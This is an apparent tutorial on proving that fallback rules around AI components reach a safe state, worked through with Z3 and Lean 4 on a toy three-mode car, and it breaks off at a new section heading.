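# Proving that AI fallback rules reach a safe state, with SMT solvers and proof assistants

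## What a fallback rule is, and what it means to prove one safe

A fallback rule explicitly specifies what a system does when its AI component fails or becomes untrustworthy. The component may crash, respond too late or request something outside its permitted range. The system then stops, refuses, hands over to a simpler controller or calls a person. Fallback rules are ordinary software and usually small, which makes them good candidates for formal verification. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a system behaves in every case its description allows. Much of this verification uses two kinds of program, SMT solvers and proof assistants. An SMT solver, such as Z3, searches for values that satisfy a logical formula with arithmetic, or shows that there are none. In a proof assistant, such as Lean 4, a person or an AI writes a proof and a small kernel checks each step.

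### Why designers put a small rule around a large component

Engineers add such a rule because they can prove little about the AI component itself. A neural network that steers a car is a very long list of numbers fitted to data, and nobody has a compact description of what it will do on the next input. Some researchers try to verify neural controllers directly, but Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) judged in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that these systems are often too complex and changeable for rigorous guarantees. Testing alone is not enough where the stakes are high. In commercial aviation, for example, the worst failures must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and no test programme flies that long.

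Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which a primary controller pursues the task. This controller may be a neural network, a conventional program or a human being. A separate monitor detects faults and triggers the fallback rule, and a simple backup controller then takes over. Engineers call the version with a plain switch between the two controllers the Simplex architecture. The proof concerns only the monitor, the switch and the backup, so it gets no harder as the primary controller grows and does not have to be repeated for each new version of that controller. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the arrangement raises confidence in a system but is no substitute for having some confidence in the primary controller to begin with.

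This also applies when the primary controller is a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 over Arizona, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), whose designers had not needed a model of the pilot's behavior, detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

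The most familiar AI example is the driverless car. Waymo's driverless taxis have a second onboard computer that can bring the car to a safe stop if it detects a failure in the first, Fox News reported in August 2026. Waymo tells riders on its help page that its cars are programmed to pull over or, if necessary, stop in the road. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Some of the systems they cover rely on a person to take over on request. If that person does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe and controlled condition, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security firm AUTOCRYPT.

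For an AI agent, meaning a language model that acts through software tools, the fallback is usually to refuse the action. If an agent can send payments, for example, a small program between the agent and the bank can compare each transfer with a written limit. The program refuses the transfer if the amount is too high or the comparison fails to finish, so the money stays where it was. In a clinic, the fallback is often to hand the case to a person. A program that grades eye scans can withhold its grade when the image is blurred and put the case in a doctor's queue.

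A safe state, such as stopped, refused or waiting for a doctor, is a condition that the designers judge acceptable to remain in after a failure. Others may disagree with that judgment. A scan waiting in a queue, for example, is safe only if somebody looks at it in time. When a power cut hit San Francisco, Waymo's cars appeared to stop in intersections and active traffic lanes. A commentary published by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society cited the resulting jams as a reason to set a minimum standard for the "minimal risk condition", the car industry's name for a safe state. A proof can show that a car reaches the condition its designers chose, but it cannot settle whether that condition is acceptable.

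### A car with three modes

A simplified, imaginary car can show what such a proof involves. It has three modes: Nominal, in which the AI drives; Stopping, in which the fallback rule brakes; and Stopped. Its speed v is a whole number from 0 to 10. At each time step, the car reads a true-or-false fault signal from its monitor. The car starts in Nominal with v at 0 and then follows these rules.

| Mode now | Condition | Next mode | Next speed |
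|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | no fault | Nominal | any whole number from 0 to 10, picked by the AI |
| Nominal | fault | Stopping | unchanged |
| Stopping | v above 0 | Stopping | v − 2, but not below 0 |
| Stopping | v = 0 | Stopped | 0 |
| Stopped | always | Stopped | 0 |

This is a state machine, which is a set of possible states with rules that determine which state can follow which. Each state here is a pair of a mode and a speed. It is also a formal model, a mathematical description of the rules and their surroundings, which are the AI and the fault signal, which may take either value at any step.

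Most importantly, the formal model contains no neural network and does not assume that the AI drives sensibly. The AI's chosen speed may jump from 0 to 10 and back at every step, so anything proved about the car holds for a good AI, a bad one and one that somebody has tampered with. The model's only assumption about the AI is that the chosen speed lies between 0 and 10. In a real car, code would have to enforce this limit, typically by replacing any larger request with 10. Without that code, an AI could request 12, and the car would need one more step to stop than the rules guarantee.

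A specification is the exact statement that someone wants to prove about the formal model. For this car it has two parts:

1. Whenever the mode is Stopped, v = 0.
2. Whenever the car reads a fault in Nominal, it is in Stopped within seven steps, counting the step that reads the fault as the first.

The first is a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens; here the bad thing is a car that counts as stopped while it is still moving. The second is a progress property, a statement that something required does happen. (Computer scientists usually say "liveness", and strict usage keeps that word for promises without a deadline, since a missed deadline is itself a bad event at a definite moment.)

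Seven steps is the worst case. In the first step, a car at speed 10 reads a fault and enters Stopping, still at 10. Five steps of braking take it through 8, 6, 4 and 2 to 0, and a seventh step moves it to Stopped. A car at speed 9 also takes seven steps, because its last braking step removes only 1. A car already at rest needs two. If the designers had promised six steps, the sequence "the AI picks 10, then a fault" would have been a counterexample, meaning a concrete input or sequence of events that breaks the property.

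A test looks for such a sequence by running the rules on one sequence of events, chosen by a person or a random generator, and comparing the outcome with the expected one. If the outcome is wrong, the tester has found a counterexample. If it is right, the tester has learned about that sequence and has weaker or stronger evidence about the others. In twenty steps without a single fault, the AI in this car can produce 11 to the power 20 different speed histories. A proof covers all of them by reasoning about the rules themselves. The car can enter Stopped only from Stopping with v at 0, and nothing in Stopped changes v, so no history of any length can lead to a moving car in Stopped. Z3 reaches this kind of result by searching for a violation and finding none, and Lean by checking a written argument. Because this car has only 33 combinations of mode and speed, a tester could try every possible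 step from each of them, which would amount to a proof. Timers, counters and finely graded sensor readings soon create too many combinations to test this way.

### How a car can be safe and never stop

Under the rules in the table, a single fault reading takes the car out of service permanently. Few operators would accept that, because monitors raise false alarms and users may disable a system that reacts to them. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. So a designer might add a recovery rule that returns the car from Stopping to Nominal, with v unchanged, if the fault signal has cleared. The car still brakes while the fault lasts, and Stopped is still permanent.

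The safety property still holds after this change, because the car still enters Stopped only from Stopping with v at 0. The progress property fails. Suppose the AI picks speed 10, the top speed. The car then reads a fault and enters Stopping at 10. At the next step the signal is clear, so the car returns to Nominal, still at 10. If fault and clear readings keep alternating, the car never brakes. The AI can't change the speed either, because the car reads a fault each time it is back in Nominal. "Whenever the mode is Stopped, v = 0" stays true throughout, because the mode is never Stopped. A tester who switched the fault on and left it on would miss this failure, because the car would stop within seven steps every time.

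Flickering signals are common enough in practice. In their review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that many safety methods assume instant and certain fault detection. Real faults tend to be gradual or ambiguous, as when a sensor drifts out of calibration, and a controller can then switch rapidly back and forth between modes.

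The same review distinguishes the two properties mathematically. While a car carries on with its task, safety means invariance, so the state must remain inside a set of acceptable states. Once the car has to give up the task, the aim becomes convergence, which means that for some finite number of steps K, the car stays within the acceptable states up to step K and is in a safe state from step K onwards. K is at most 7 for the original three-mode car, but no such K exists for the car with the recovery rule.

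The recovery rule gets wrong when to return control to the primary controller. Hobbs and colleagues call a fallback "unlatched" if it returns control as soon as the triggering condition clears, and "latched" if it stays in charge until a separate release condition holds. Auto GCAS is latched until the aircraft is on a collision-free course, and other systems wait for a human operator. In the three-mode car, both properties would still hold if only a person could release the fallback, and only after the car had reached Stopped.

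Another, easier repair is to weaken the specification. "The car is in Stopped within seven steps of any fault that lasts for all seven" is true of the car with the recovery rule, and a solver would confirm it. But it is also true when the fault flickers on and off and the car continues at speed 10 forever. A reader who sees only the word "proved" cannot tell which specification was used, so the exact statement matters as much as the proof.

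### What the formal model leaves out

Even in the stronger specification, the car has a speed but no position, so nobody can state, let alone prove, that it stops before it hits something. If the car moves a distance equal to its new speed at each step, a car that reads a fault at speed 10 covers another 30 units of road before it stops. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but no controller can now prevent the crash. A fuller formal model would therefore need positions and a monitor that acts while the car can still stop in time. Hobbs and colleagues also state that guarantees derived from a formal model no longer hold when the real system departs significantly from it.

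The seven-step count is also a simplification because it starts when the signal reads "fault". That may be some time after the fault occurs, and if the monitor misses the fault, the count never starts. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose measuring these delays separately in driverless cars. They would record how long detection took, how long the fallback manoeuvre took to begin and when the car reached a safe state, then compare the result with the time available before the fault leads to a hazard. They also distinguish the fallback as designed from what the car can achieve on a given road. For example, a car designed to pull over on to the shoulder may be unable to do so if something blocks it. Their proposal is a framework without field results, but the distinction applies to any proof of this kind, since a proof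 by itself supports only the fallback as designed.

A proof establishes what follows from a formal model, so its practical value is partly an empirical question. Case studies of vehicles, aircraft and AI agents show how far engineers have applied such proofs to working systems. In controlled comparisons, researchers apply proof and testing to the same rules and count what each method finds. Records of verified software in use include defects that appeared despite the proofs, and accident reports describe fallbacks that worked as specified while people were still harmed. Standards bodies have to judge how much weight to give this evidence before a product reaches the public.

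## How an SMT solver checks every case of a rule set

An SMT solver checks whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that at least one choice of values for its variables makes it true. Over the whole numbers, "x > 7 and x < 9" is satisfiable, because x = 8 makes it true, but "x > 7 and x < 8" is not. To prove that a fallback rule meets its specification, an engineer writes a formula that combines the rule with a violation of the specification. If no values satisfy the formula, the violation cannot happen.

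### Boolean search with an arithmetic solver attached

The simplest satisfiability problems contain only true-or-false variables, and programs called SAT solvers search for their solutions. A car's speed does not fit naturally into that form. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", and a theory here is a set of fixed meanings for symbols such as + and <, together with a procedure that decides whether statements using them can all be true at once. Z3 has theories for arithmetic, arrays, text strings and fixed-width machine numbers, among others. Its ordinary integers have no upper limit, but a 32-bit counter in a real controller eventually overflows, so an engineer worried about overflow would use the machine numbers.

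Most SMT solvers combine the two kinds of reasoning in a loop known as DPLL(T). The letters DPLL are the initials of the four inventors of an early SAT algorithm, and T stands for the theory. Bjørner, Eisenhofer and colleagues, in *Z3 Internals (Draft)*, a guide by developers of Z3, illustrate the loop with this formula:

(x > 0 or y > 0) and x + y < 0

The Boolean search ignores the arithmetic at first and treats each of the three comparisons as a true-or-false variable. The formula requires x + y < 0 to be true. Suppose the search then sets both x > 0 and y > 0 to true. This satisfies the Boolean formula, but the arithmetic solver rejects it because two positive numbers cannot have a negative sum. The solver returns the reason as a new constraint, that x > 0 and y > 0 are not both true. The search adds this constraint to the formula, goes back to its last choice and sets y > 0 to false.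 The arithmetic solver accepts this assignment, which holds for x = 1 and y = −2, for example.

That single rejection ruled out every pair of positive numbers, an infinite set, without the solver trying any pair individually. This is how it can cover all cases. The arithmetic solver can also rule out a bad choice before the search completes it. Once x > 0 and x + y < 0 are both fixed, it can derive that y > 0 is false. If the formula had "and" in place of "or", the search would have no choice left to undo, and the solver would return "unsatisfiable".

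### Asking for a violation

An SMT solver checks whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that it has at least one solution, but a specification must hold in every case. A statement is true for all values exactly when its negation is true for none, so Microsoft's *Propositional Logic*, a page of the official Z3 guide, tells users to prove a statement by checking whether its negation is satisfiable. If the solver returns `unsat`, the statement is proved for every input. If it returns `sat`, it also provides a counterexample, a set of values that break the statement.

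Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a Z3-based checker for access policies and gives a small example. An engineer assumes that every network request uses either a port above 1024 or a port no higher than 80. The checker searches the integers for a port that meets neither condition and returns 81.

Users can easily forget to negate the property they want to prove. *SMT-based Model Checking of Transition Systems* (Bourke, 2023) illustrates this for students with one of De Morgan's laws, which equates "not (P or Q)" with "(not P) and (not Q)". If they assert the law itself, Z3 returns `sat`, which means only that the law is true for at least one choice of P and Q. To prove the law, they have to assert its negation and get `unsat`. The same mistake with a fallback rule would prove only that the car stops in time in at least one possible history, which is about as much as one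 successful test would show.

Z3 can also return `unknown`, for example when it runs out of time or when its methods cannot settle the formula, and this proves nothing either way. A script that reports success whenever the answer is not `sat` would count a timeout as a proof. Requiring `unsat` avoids this error. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer* (2026), a study that applied Z3 to clinical rules, reported every `unknown` as an abstention, although its verifier briefly contained this bug. Google's checker has a separate verdict, "Inconclusive", for results that depend on a function it cannot interpret.

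### The seven-step promise in Z3

Whenever the three-mode car reads a fault in Nominal, it reaches Stopped within seven steps. Modeling the car and searching for a violation of this progress property takes about twenty lines of code in Z3's Python interface.

```python
from z3 import *

NOMINAL, STOPPING, STOPPED = 0, 1, 2

def step(m, v, fault, m2, v2):
    return Or(
        And(m == NOMINAL, Not(fault), m2 == NOMINAL, 0 <= v2, v2 <= 10),
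        And(m == NOMINAL, fault, m2 == STOPPING, v2 == v),
        And(m == STOPPING, v > 0, m2 == STOPPING, v2 == If(v > 2, v - 2, 0)),
        And(m == STOPPING, v == 0, m2 == STOPPED, v2 == 0),
        And(m == STOPPED, m2 == STOPPED, v2 == 0))

def search(k):
    m, v = IntVector("m", k + 1), IntVector("v", k + 1)
    fault = BoolVector("fault", k)
    s = Solver()
    s.add(m[0] == NOMINAL, 0 <= v[0], v[0] <= 10, fault[0])
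    for i in range(k):
        s.add(step(m[i], v[i], fault[i], m[i + 1], v[i + 1]))
    s.add(m[k] != STOPPED)
    return s.check()

print(search(7))   # unsat
print(search(6))   # sat
```

The function `step` expresses the five rows of the car's table as a formula. The formula is true when mode `m2` and speed `v2` can follow mode `m` and speed `v`. The first row lets the AI choose any new speed from 0 to 10.

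The function `search` creates a separate set of variables for each moment, so `v[0]` is the speed at the start and `v[3]` is the speed three steps later. Engineers call this unrolling the rules. The first `s.add` line starts the car in Nominal at any speed, with a fault. The loop requires each state to follow from the one before, and the last `s.add` line asserts the violation, which is that the car is not in Stopped after k steps. Checking only the final mode is enough because Stopped is permanent. If a person could release the car from Stopped, the violation would instead be that none of the k modes after the start is Stopped.

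For seven steps the solver returns `unsat`, so the promise holds. For six steps it returns `sat`, and the satisfying assignment has a starting speed of 9 or 10. Adding the constraint `v[0] <= 8` changes the six-step result to `unsat`, which confirms that only these two speeds need the seventh step.

The DPLL(T) loop reaches these answers by choosing which row applies at each step, while the arithmetic solver handles the speeds. To avoid Stopped for six steps, the car must take the fault row once and the braking row five times. The braking row applies only while the speed is above 0, so its fifth use requires v − 8 > 0, where v is the starting speed. Starting speeds of 9 and 10 satisfy this. To last seven steps, the car would have to brake a sixth time, which requires v − 10 > 0. This contradicts the speed limit of 10, so the solver rules out all 11 starting speeds at once.

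This seven-step check amounts to a proof about a car that may drive for years because it covers every fault the car can ever read in Nominal. The query starts in Nominal at an arbitrary speed, and the car's speed in that mode is always between 0 and 10. The rules depend only on the current mode, speed and fault signal, so earlier history cannot affect what follows. Nothing after the seventh step can affect whether the car met the deadline.

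### Reading the counterexample

To add the recovery rule, which returns the car to Nominal when the fault signal clears, an engineer replaces the two Stopping rows with three:

```python
        And(m == STOPPING, Not(fault), m2 == NOMINAL, v2 == v),
        And(m == STOPPING, fault, v > 0, m2 == STOPPING,
            v2 == If(v > 2, v - 2, 0)),
        And(m == STOPPING, fault, v == 0, m2 == STOPPED, v2 == 0),
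```

Now `search(7)` returns `sat`. The command `s.model()`, placed before the `return` line, retrieves the values (Z3 calls any satisfying assignment a model). One assignment that satisfies the query is this:

| Step | Mode | Speed | Signal | Next mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nominal | 10 | fault | Stopping |
| 2 | Stopping | 10 | clear | Nominal |
| 3 | Nominal | 10 | fault | Stopping |
| 4 | Stopping | 10 | clear | Nominal |
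| 5 | Nominal | 10 | fault | Stopping |
| 6 | Stopping | 10 | clear | Nominal |
| 7 | Nominal | 10 | fault | Stopping |

This is the flickering signal from the previous section. The pattern can repeat forever, so replacing 7 with 700 would still give `sat`.

Z3 returns any one satisfying assignment, and which one may depend on its version. It could also return a single fault reading followed by six clear ones, with the AI driving normally again. That history breaks the specification too, but the recovery rule was meant to allow it. An engineer who saw only this history might conclude that the specification was too strict and relax it, without learning about the flickering signal. To direct the search towards that signal, the engineer can add a constraint that requires a fault at steps 1, 3, 5 and 7. This excludes the harmless history, and Z3 still returns `sat`.

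Assumptions can also hide a real problem. The line `s.add(*fault)` asserts that the fault lasts throughout, and with it the seven-step query returns `unsat` again. This is the weakened specification from the previous section, so adding one line can narrow the guarantee from all faults to only lasting ones.

*Verification for Dummies*, an introduction by the French software company OCamlPro, explains that a counterexample is easier to trust than a proof because anyone can replay it on the original program. If the program behaves differently, the translation into formulas was wrong. An `unsat` result includes nothing to replay, so a translation error can go unnoticed and the proof may not apply to the original program. The clinical verifier's developers therefore replayed every counterexample and checked the verifier's results against a separate program that explored the same cases without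 a solver.

### Properties that must hold forever

The car's safety property, that v = 0 whenever the mode is Stopped, has no deadline. It has to hold after any number of steps. The usual first attempt is bounded model checking, which researchers introduced in 1999. (Model checking is the general name for automatically checking a formal model against a specification.) The engineer starts the car in its real initial state, unrolls k steps and asks whether any state along the way violates the property. With I for the initial condition, T for one step and P for the property, the formula is:

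I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ))

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The formula is satisfiable exactly when a counterexample of at most k steps exists (theorem in lecture slides from the technical university TU Graz, 2022). So `unsat` for k = 20 doesn't rule out a counterexample of 21 steps. Bounded model checking is good at finding defects, but it becomes a proof only if someone shows that longer histories add nothing new.

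*Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* (Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck, 2000) shows how to recognise that point in a system with finitely many states. If the system can reach a bad state, it can do so by a path that never repeats a state, because any loop can be cut out. The solver can therefore stop once no loop-free path of length k exists. In the three-mode car, the longest loop-free path from the start has 17 steps. On that path, the AI tries all 11 speeds in Nominal, ending on 10, and the car then passes through six Stopping states to Stopped.

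That bound is needlessly high, because the car can reach each of its possible states within two steps of the start. Sheeran and colleagues noticed the same gap and described a variant that considers only shortest paths, but its formulas are too complex for a plain SAT solver. TU Graz's *Verifying Reachability Properties with k-induction* (2024) lists the size of k for large systems as the drawback of raising k until no loop-free path is that long.

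Induction avoids most of this work. Ordinary induction has a base case, that the initial state satisfies the property, and a step case, that no state with the property leads to a state without it. If both hold, the property holds after any number of steps. SMT solvers do not carry out induction by themselves, as Bourke points out, so a person or another program has to pose the two cases as separate queries. For the car's safety property, the base case holds because the car starts in Nominal, and the step case holds because every row of `step` that leads to Stopped sets the speed to 0. Both negated queries therefore return `unsat`, which proves the property for histories of any length.

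### When one state is not enough

Many true properties fail the ordinary step case because the solver may start from a state that the real system can never reach. For example, suppose the original car, without the recovery rule, also has a counter t that is 0 when the car enters Stopping and rises by 1 at each further step there. The property to prove is that t is at most 5 while the mode is Stopping.

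This is the seven-step promise in another form. The car enters Stopping in the first step with t = 0, may stay there while t rises to 5 in the sixth, and has to leave in the seventh. In the original car it can leave only for Stopped. (With the recovery rule the counter would still never exceed 5, because it restarts each time the car returns to Stopping, and the car might never stop. The counter property stands in for the promise only as long as Stopping has no other exit.)

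Sheeran and colleagues' method, now known as k-induction, strengthens the step case by assuming the property in k consecutive states instead of one. The base case grows to match: the property must hold in the first k states from the start, which is a bounded check. This code poses the step case for the counter:

```python
def induction_step(k):
    m, v, t = [IntVector(name, k + 1) for name in ("m", "v", "t")]
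    fault = BoolVector("fault", k)
    s = Solver()
    for i in range(k + 1):
        s.add(0 <= v[i], v[i] <= 10)
    for i in range(k):
        s.add(step(m[i], v[i], fault[i], m[i + 1], v[i + 1]))
        stays = And(m[i] == STOPPING, m[i + 1] == STOPPING)
        s.add(t[i + 1] == If(stays, t[i] + 1, 0))
        s.add(Implies(m[i] == STOPPING, t[i] <= 5))
    s.add(m[k] == STOPPING, t[k] > 5)
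    return s.check()

print(induction_step(5))   # sat
print(induction_step(6))   # unsat
```

With five states the step case fails. One satisfying assignment begins in Stopping with t = 1 and v = 10, and the car then brakes as usual:

| t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The first five states satisfy the property, and the sixth violates it. But no real run contains the first state. By the time t reaches 1, the car has already braked once, so its speed is at most 8. The query doesn't describe how the car reached that state, so the solver doesn't rule it out.

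If we assume six states, the run must begin one step earlier, with t = 0. A speed of 10 at t = 1 requires a speed of 12 at t = 0, and the other possible run, with speed 9 at t = 1, requires 11. Both exceed the limit, so the answer is `unsat`. Since the base case also holds, the counter property is proved for all time. The `sat` answer with five states was therefore not evidence of a defect in the car. In the step case of an induction, `sat` means only that the argument does not yet work, so a tool would mislead its users if it reported the run as a counterexample.

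The line that limits v to the range from 0 to 10 is essential. Without it, the solver can always start the run further back, at a higher speed and with a negative value of t, and no k is large enough. Ordinary induction proves that v stays in this range, so the engineer can assume it. For finite systems, Sheeran and colleagues show that k-induction eventually succeeds on every true property, provided the query also excludes paths that repeat a state. Otherwise the solver could go round a loop of unreachable good states any number of times before moving to a bad one. Excluding these paths takes a lot of computation, since the number of extra constraints grows with the square of the path length. Most of the examples Sheeran and colleagues tried needed only small depths, though they expected some systems to be too deep for the method.

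An engineer can also prove a stronger property instead of looking at more states. While the car is in Stopping, v + 2t is at most 10, because each braking step normally takes 2 from the speed and adds 1 to the counter, which leaves the sum unchanged. (A step from speed 1 removes only 1, so the sum rises by 1. But before that step the sum is odd and therefore at most 9, so it still cannot pass 10.) Together with the range of v, this property passes the step case with k = 1. It also implies that t is at most 5, since v cannot be negative. A condition like this, which is true at the start and preserved by every step, is called an inductive invariant. To find one, an engineer has to understand why the car stops, whereas raising k takes only computing time. Newer algorithms such as IC3, published in 2011, search for such invariants automatically.

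### Proofs about histories that cannot happen

An `unsat` answer means that the whole formula has no solution, and the reason may be unrelated to the rules. Suppose an engineer means to limit the starting speed to 10 but types `v[0] > 10` in one place and leaves `v[0] <= 10` in another. No speed satisfies both, so the query returns `unsat` whatever property the engineer checks, even the claim that the car never stops. This is a vacuous proof, one that holds only because its assumptions can never be met.

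The basic safeguard is to run the query again without the negated property. The assumptions alone should give `sat`, and the satisfying assignment should look like something the system could really do. Z3's `push` and `pop` commands, described in Microsoft's *Basic Commands*, make this convenient by letting a script add a constraint, run a check and then remove the constraint. The same precaution applies to Google's policy checker, which proves that the conditions users list under "assert" hold wherever those under "assume" do. If two assumptions contradict each other, every assertion follows.

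Conflicting rules can cause a subtler version of the problem. OCamlPro's tutorial describes a stopwatch with a reset button. One rule sets the count to 0 when someone presses reset, and another adds 1 to the count while the watch is running. If someone presses reset on a running watch that shows 1, the next count must be both 0 and 2. No next state satisfies both rules, so the solver excludes the case where someone presses reset at that moment.

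The three-mode car can go wrong in the same way. In the code above, the rows are alternatives joined by `Or`, so if two rows apply, the car may follow either. Many engineers would more naturally write each rule as a separate "if … then" constraint. In that style, if someone adds "if the mode is Stopping and the signal is clear, the next mode is Nominal" and leaves the old rule, "if the mode is Stopping and v is above 0, the next mode is Stopping", the two rules conflict. A clear signal during braking then leaves the car with no possible next state. The same happens at v = 0, where the existing rule for that case leads to Stopped. The solver discards all these histories and keeps only those in which the fault lasts. The seven-step query therefore returns `unsat`, which appears to prove the promise even though the recovery rule breaks it.

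The basic safeguard, running the query without the negated property, does not catch this mistake. That query is satisfiable because a car with a lasting fault stops normally. The engineer has to check specifically that every state has a next state for every input, which Sheeran and colleagues assume at the start of their method. The car has 33 combinations of mode and speed, each with two possible signal values, so the check takes 66 short queries. Any query that returns `unsat` points to a missing or contradictory rule.

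A more robust solution is to order the rules by priority and use only the first that applies. The clinical verifier does this by translating its rule sets into a nested "if … else if … else", which always produces exactly one result. OCamlPro similarly fixes the stopwatch by giving reset priority over counting.

The proof must then cover the order of the rules too. If the car's recovery rule comes before its braking rules, the seven-step promise fails. If it comes after them, the promise holds, but only because the braking rules already cover every speed, so the recovery rule never applies. In an access-control example from Google, the last rules of a policy allow requests that come from administrators or already have approval, and refuse all others. An earlier rule admits any privileged program to the production system. Each rule looks reasonable by itself, but the earlier one matches first,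 so the checker returns a privileged production request that the policy allows with no approval and no administrator behind it.

### Comparing two copies of the rules

Some requirements compare two cases. For example, a fallback system should not lower its alarm level because a sensor has failed. The study of clinical rules phrases this as "missing data is not reassuring". If clinic staff do not know a patient's critical measurement, the patient's assigned urgency must be no lower than it would be if they knew it. The general requirement is that less information must never lower the alarm level, which mathematicians call monotonicity.

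Checking that a missing measurement never lowers the alarm requires comparing two runs of the rules. A patient with a missing measurement and a low alarm may be healthy, so the rules violate the requirement only if the same patient would get a higher alarm with the measurement present. The engineer therefore puts two copies of the rules into one formula. The copies share every input except one, which is known in the first copy and missing in the second. The negated property is that the second copy gives the lower alarm.

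Suppose the three-mode car gains a sensor that measures the gap to any obstacle ahead. Its monitor signals a fault when the gap is less than three times the speed, which is enough for the car's stopping distance from any speed up to 10. The programmer has written the rule as "if a reading is present and the gap is less than three times the speed, signal a fault". The two-copy query looks like this:

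```python
def alarm(known, gap, speed):
    return And(known, gap < 3 * speed)

gap, speed = Ints("gap speed")
s = Solver()
s.add(gap >= 0, 0 <= speed, speed <= 10)
s.add(alarm(True, gap, speed), Not(alarm(False, gap, speed)))
print(s.check())   # sat
```

One solution is a gap of 5 at speed 10. The monitor signals a fault in this case if it has the reading, but if the reading is missing, the monitor signals nothing and the AI keeps driving toward the obstacle. A tester could also find this defect, but only by thinking to remove the reading in a case where it would trigger a fault.

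The simplest repair is to treat a missing reading as a fault, and the query then returns `unsat`. This rule is fail-closed, meaning that missing data leads to refusal or a stop, never to permission. In the original car, a single fault reading takes the vehicle out of service, so a designer might prefer the monitor to use the previous gap when a reading is missing. With that gap added as an input, the query returns `sat` again, with a counterexample in which the last reading was 100, the obstacle is now 5 away, and the monitor uses the 100. To repair this version, the designer needs a limit on how far the gap can shrink between readings. The query returns `unsat` if the monitor subtracts that limit from the old reading before the comparison and the formal model assumes that real gaps obey the limit. The proof then depends on a claim about how fast other vehicles can approach, which somebody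 has to establish with evidence from the road.

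## How a proof assistant shows that the system always stops

The Z3 checks fixed the car's top speed at 10 and its braking step at 2, so an engineer has to run them again if either number changes. For the proofs about histories of any length, the engineer also had to set up the induction by hand. Z3 confirmed the base case and the step case, but no program checked that these were the right two queries. A proof assistant checks the induction as part of the proof, and one proof can cover every top speed. However, a person or an AI has to work out why the car stops.

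### Statements as types

Lean 4 is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Values in a programming language have types. For example, 5 is a number and "stop" is a piece of text. In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and its proofs are the terms of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair that contains a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that something holds for every speed v is a function that takes v and returns a proof for that speed. A false statement is a type with no terms. Lean therefore checks a proof by checking that a term has the right type, as compilers routinely do.

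*Lean*, a talk on the website of Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, includes a small example. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k, so a proof that 3 is odd consists of a value for k and a proof of the equation. Lean accepts the proof with k = 1 but rejects it with k = 2, because the equation becomes 3 = 5.

Lean's kernel makes this decision. It is a small program that, according to The Lean Language Reference, only checks proof terms. People usually don't write these terms themselves but build them with tactics, which are commands such as "do an induction" or "solve this inequality". A defective tactic may fail or build a wrong term, but the kernel rejects wrong terms, so nobody has to trust the tactics.

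### The car in Lean

```lean
inductive Mode where
  | nominal | stopping | stopped

structure State where
  mode : Mode
  v : Nat    -- speed
  t : Nat    -- steps since the car entered Stopping

def step : State → Bool → Nat → State
  | ⟨.nominal,  _,     _⟩, false, pick => ⟨.nominal,  min pick 10, 0⟩
  | ⟨.nominal,  v,     _⟩, true,  _    => ⟨.stopping, v,           0⟩
  | ⟨.stopping, v + 1, t⟩, _,     _    => ⟨.stopping, v + 1 - 2,   t + 1⟩
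  | ⟨.stopping, 0,     _⟩, _,     _    => ⟨.stopped,  0,           0⟩
  | ⟨.stopped,  _,     _⟩, _,     _    => ⟨.stopped,  0,           0⟩
```

The function `step` takes the current state, the fault signal and the speed the AI requests, and returns the next state. Its five lines correspond to the five rows of the car's table, with the counter t added. The AI may request any whole number, but `min pick 10` replaces any request above 10 with 10, so the rules now enforce the limit that the Z3 version assumed. The pattern `v + 1` matches any speed above 0. `Nat` is the type of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and its subtraction stops at 0, as the car's speed does when it brakes.

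In Z3, two conflicting rules could leave a state with no successor, removing the dangerous histories from the search. This cannot happen in the Lean version, because Lean rejects a definition by cases that omits a case, and where two cases overlap, it applies the earlier one.

The next definition fixes which states the car can reach.

```lean
inductive Reachable : State → Prop where
  | start : Reachable ⟨.nominal, 0, 0⟩
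  | next (s : State) (fault : Bool) (pick : Nat) :
      Reachable s → Reachable (step s fault pick)
```

`Prop` is Lean's name for the type of statements. The starting state is reachable, and if s is reachable, so is any state that follows s under any fault signal and any request from the AI. No other state is reachable. The definition sets no limit on the number of steps, so a theorem about all reachable states covers histories of any length.

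The safety property is that v = 0 whenever the mode is Stopped:

```lean
theorem stopped_is_still (s : State) (h : Reachable s) :
    s.mode = .stopped → s.v = 0 := by
  -- one case for each way in which a state can be reachable
  induction h with
  -- the starting state is in Nominal, so there is nothing to show
  | start => simp
  -- otherwise the car took one more step from a reachable state s
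  | next s fault pick _ _ =>
    -- split s into its mode, speed and counter
    obtain ⟨m, v, t⟩ := s
    -- try each mode, v = 0 and v > 0, and both signals; apply the row
    cases m <;> cases v <;> cases fault <;> simp [step]
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement, and everything after it is the proof. The last line creates twelve small cases. In each, the tactic `simp` replaces `step` with the row that applies, then simplifies the result. In every case, either the new mode is not Stopped or the new speed is 0.

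An induction normally also lets us assume that the previous state had the property. This proof doesn't need that assumption (the second underscore after `pick` discards it), because each row that leads to Stopped sets the speed to 0 regardless of the previous state.

### Proving more in order to prove less

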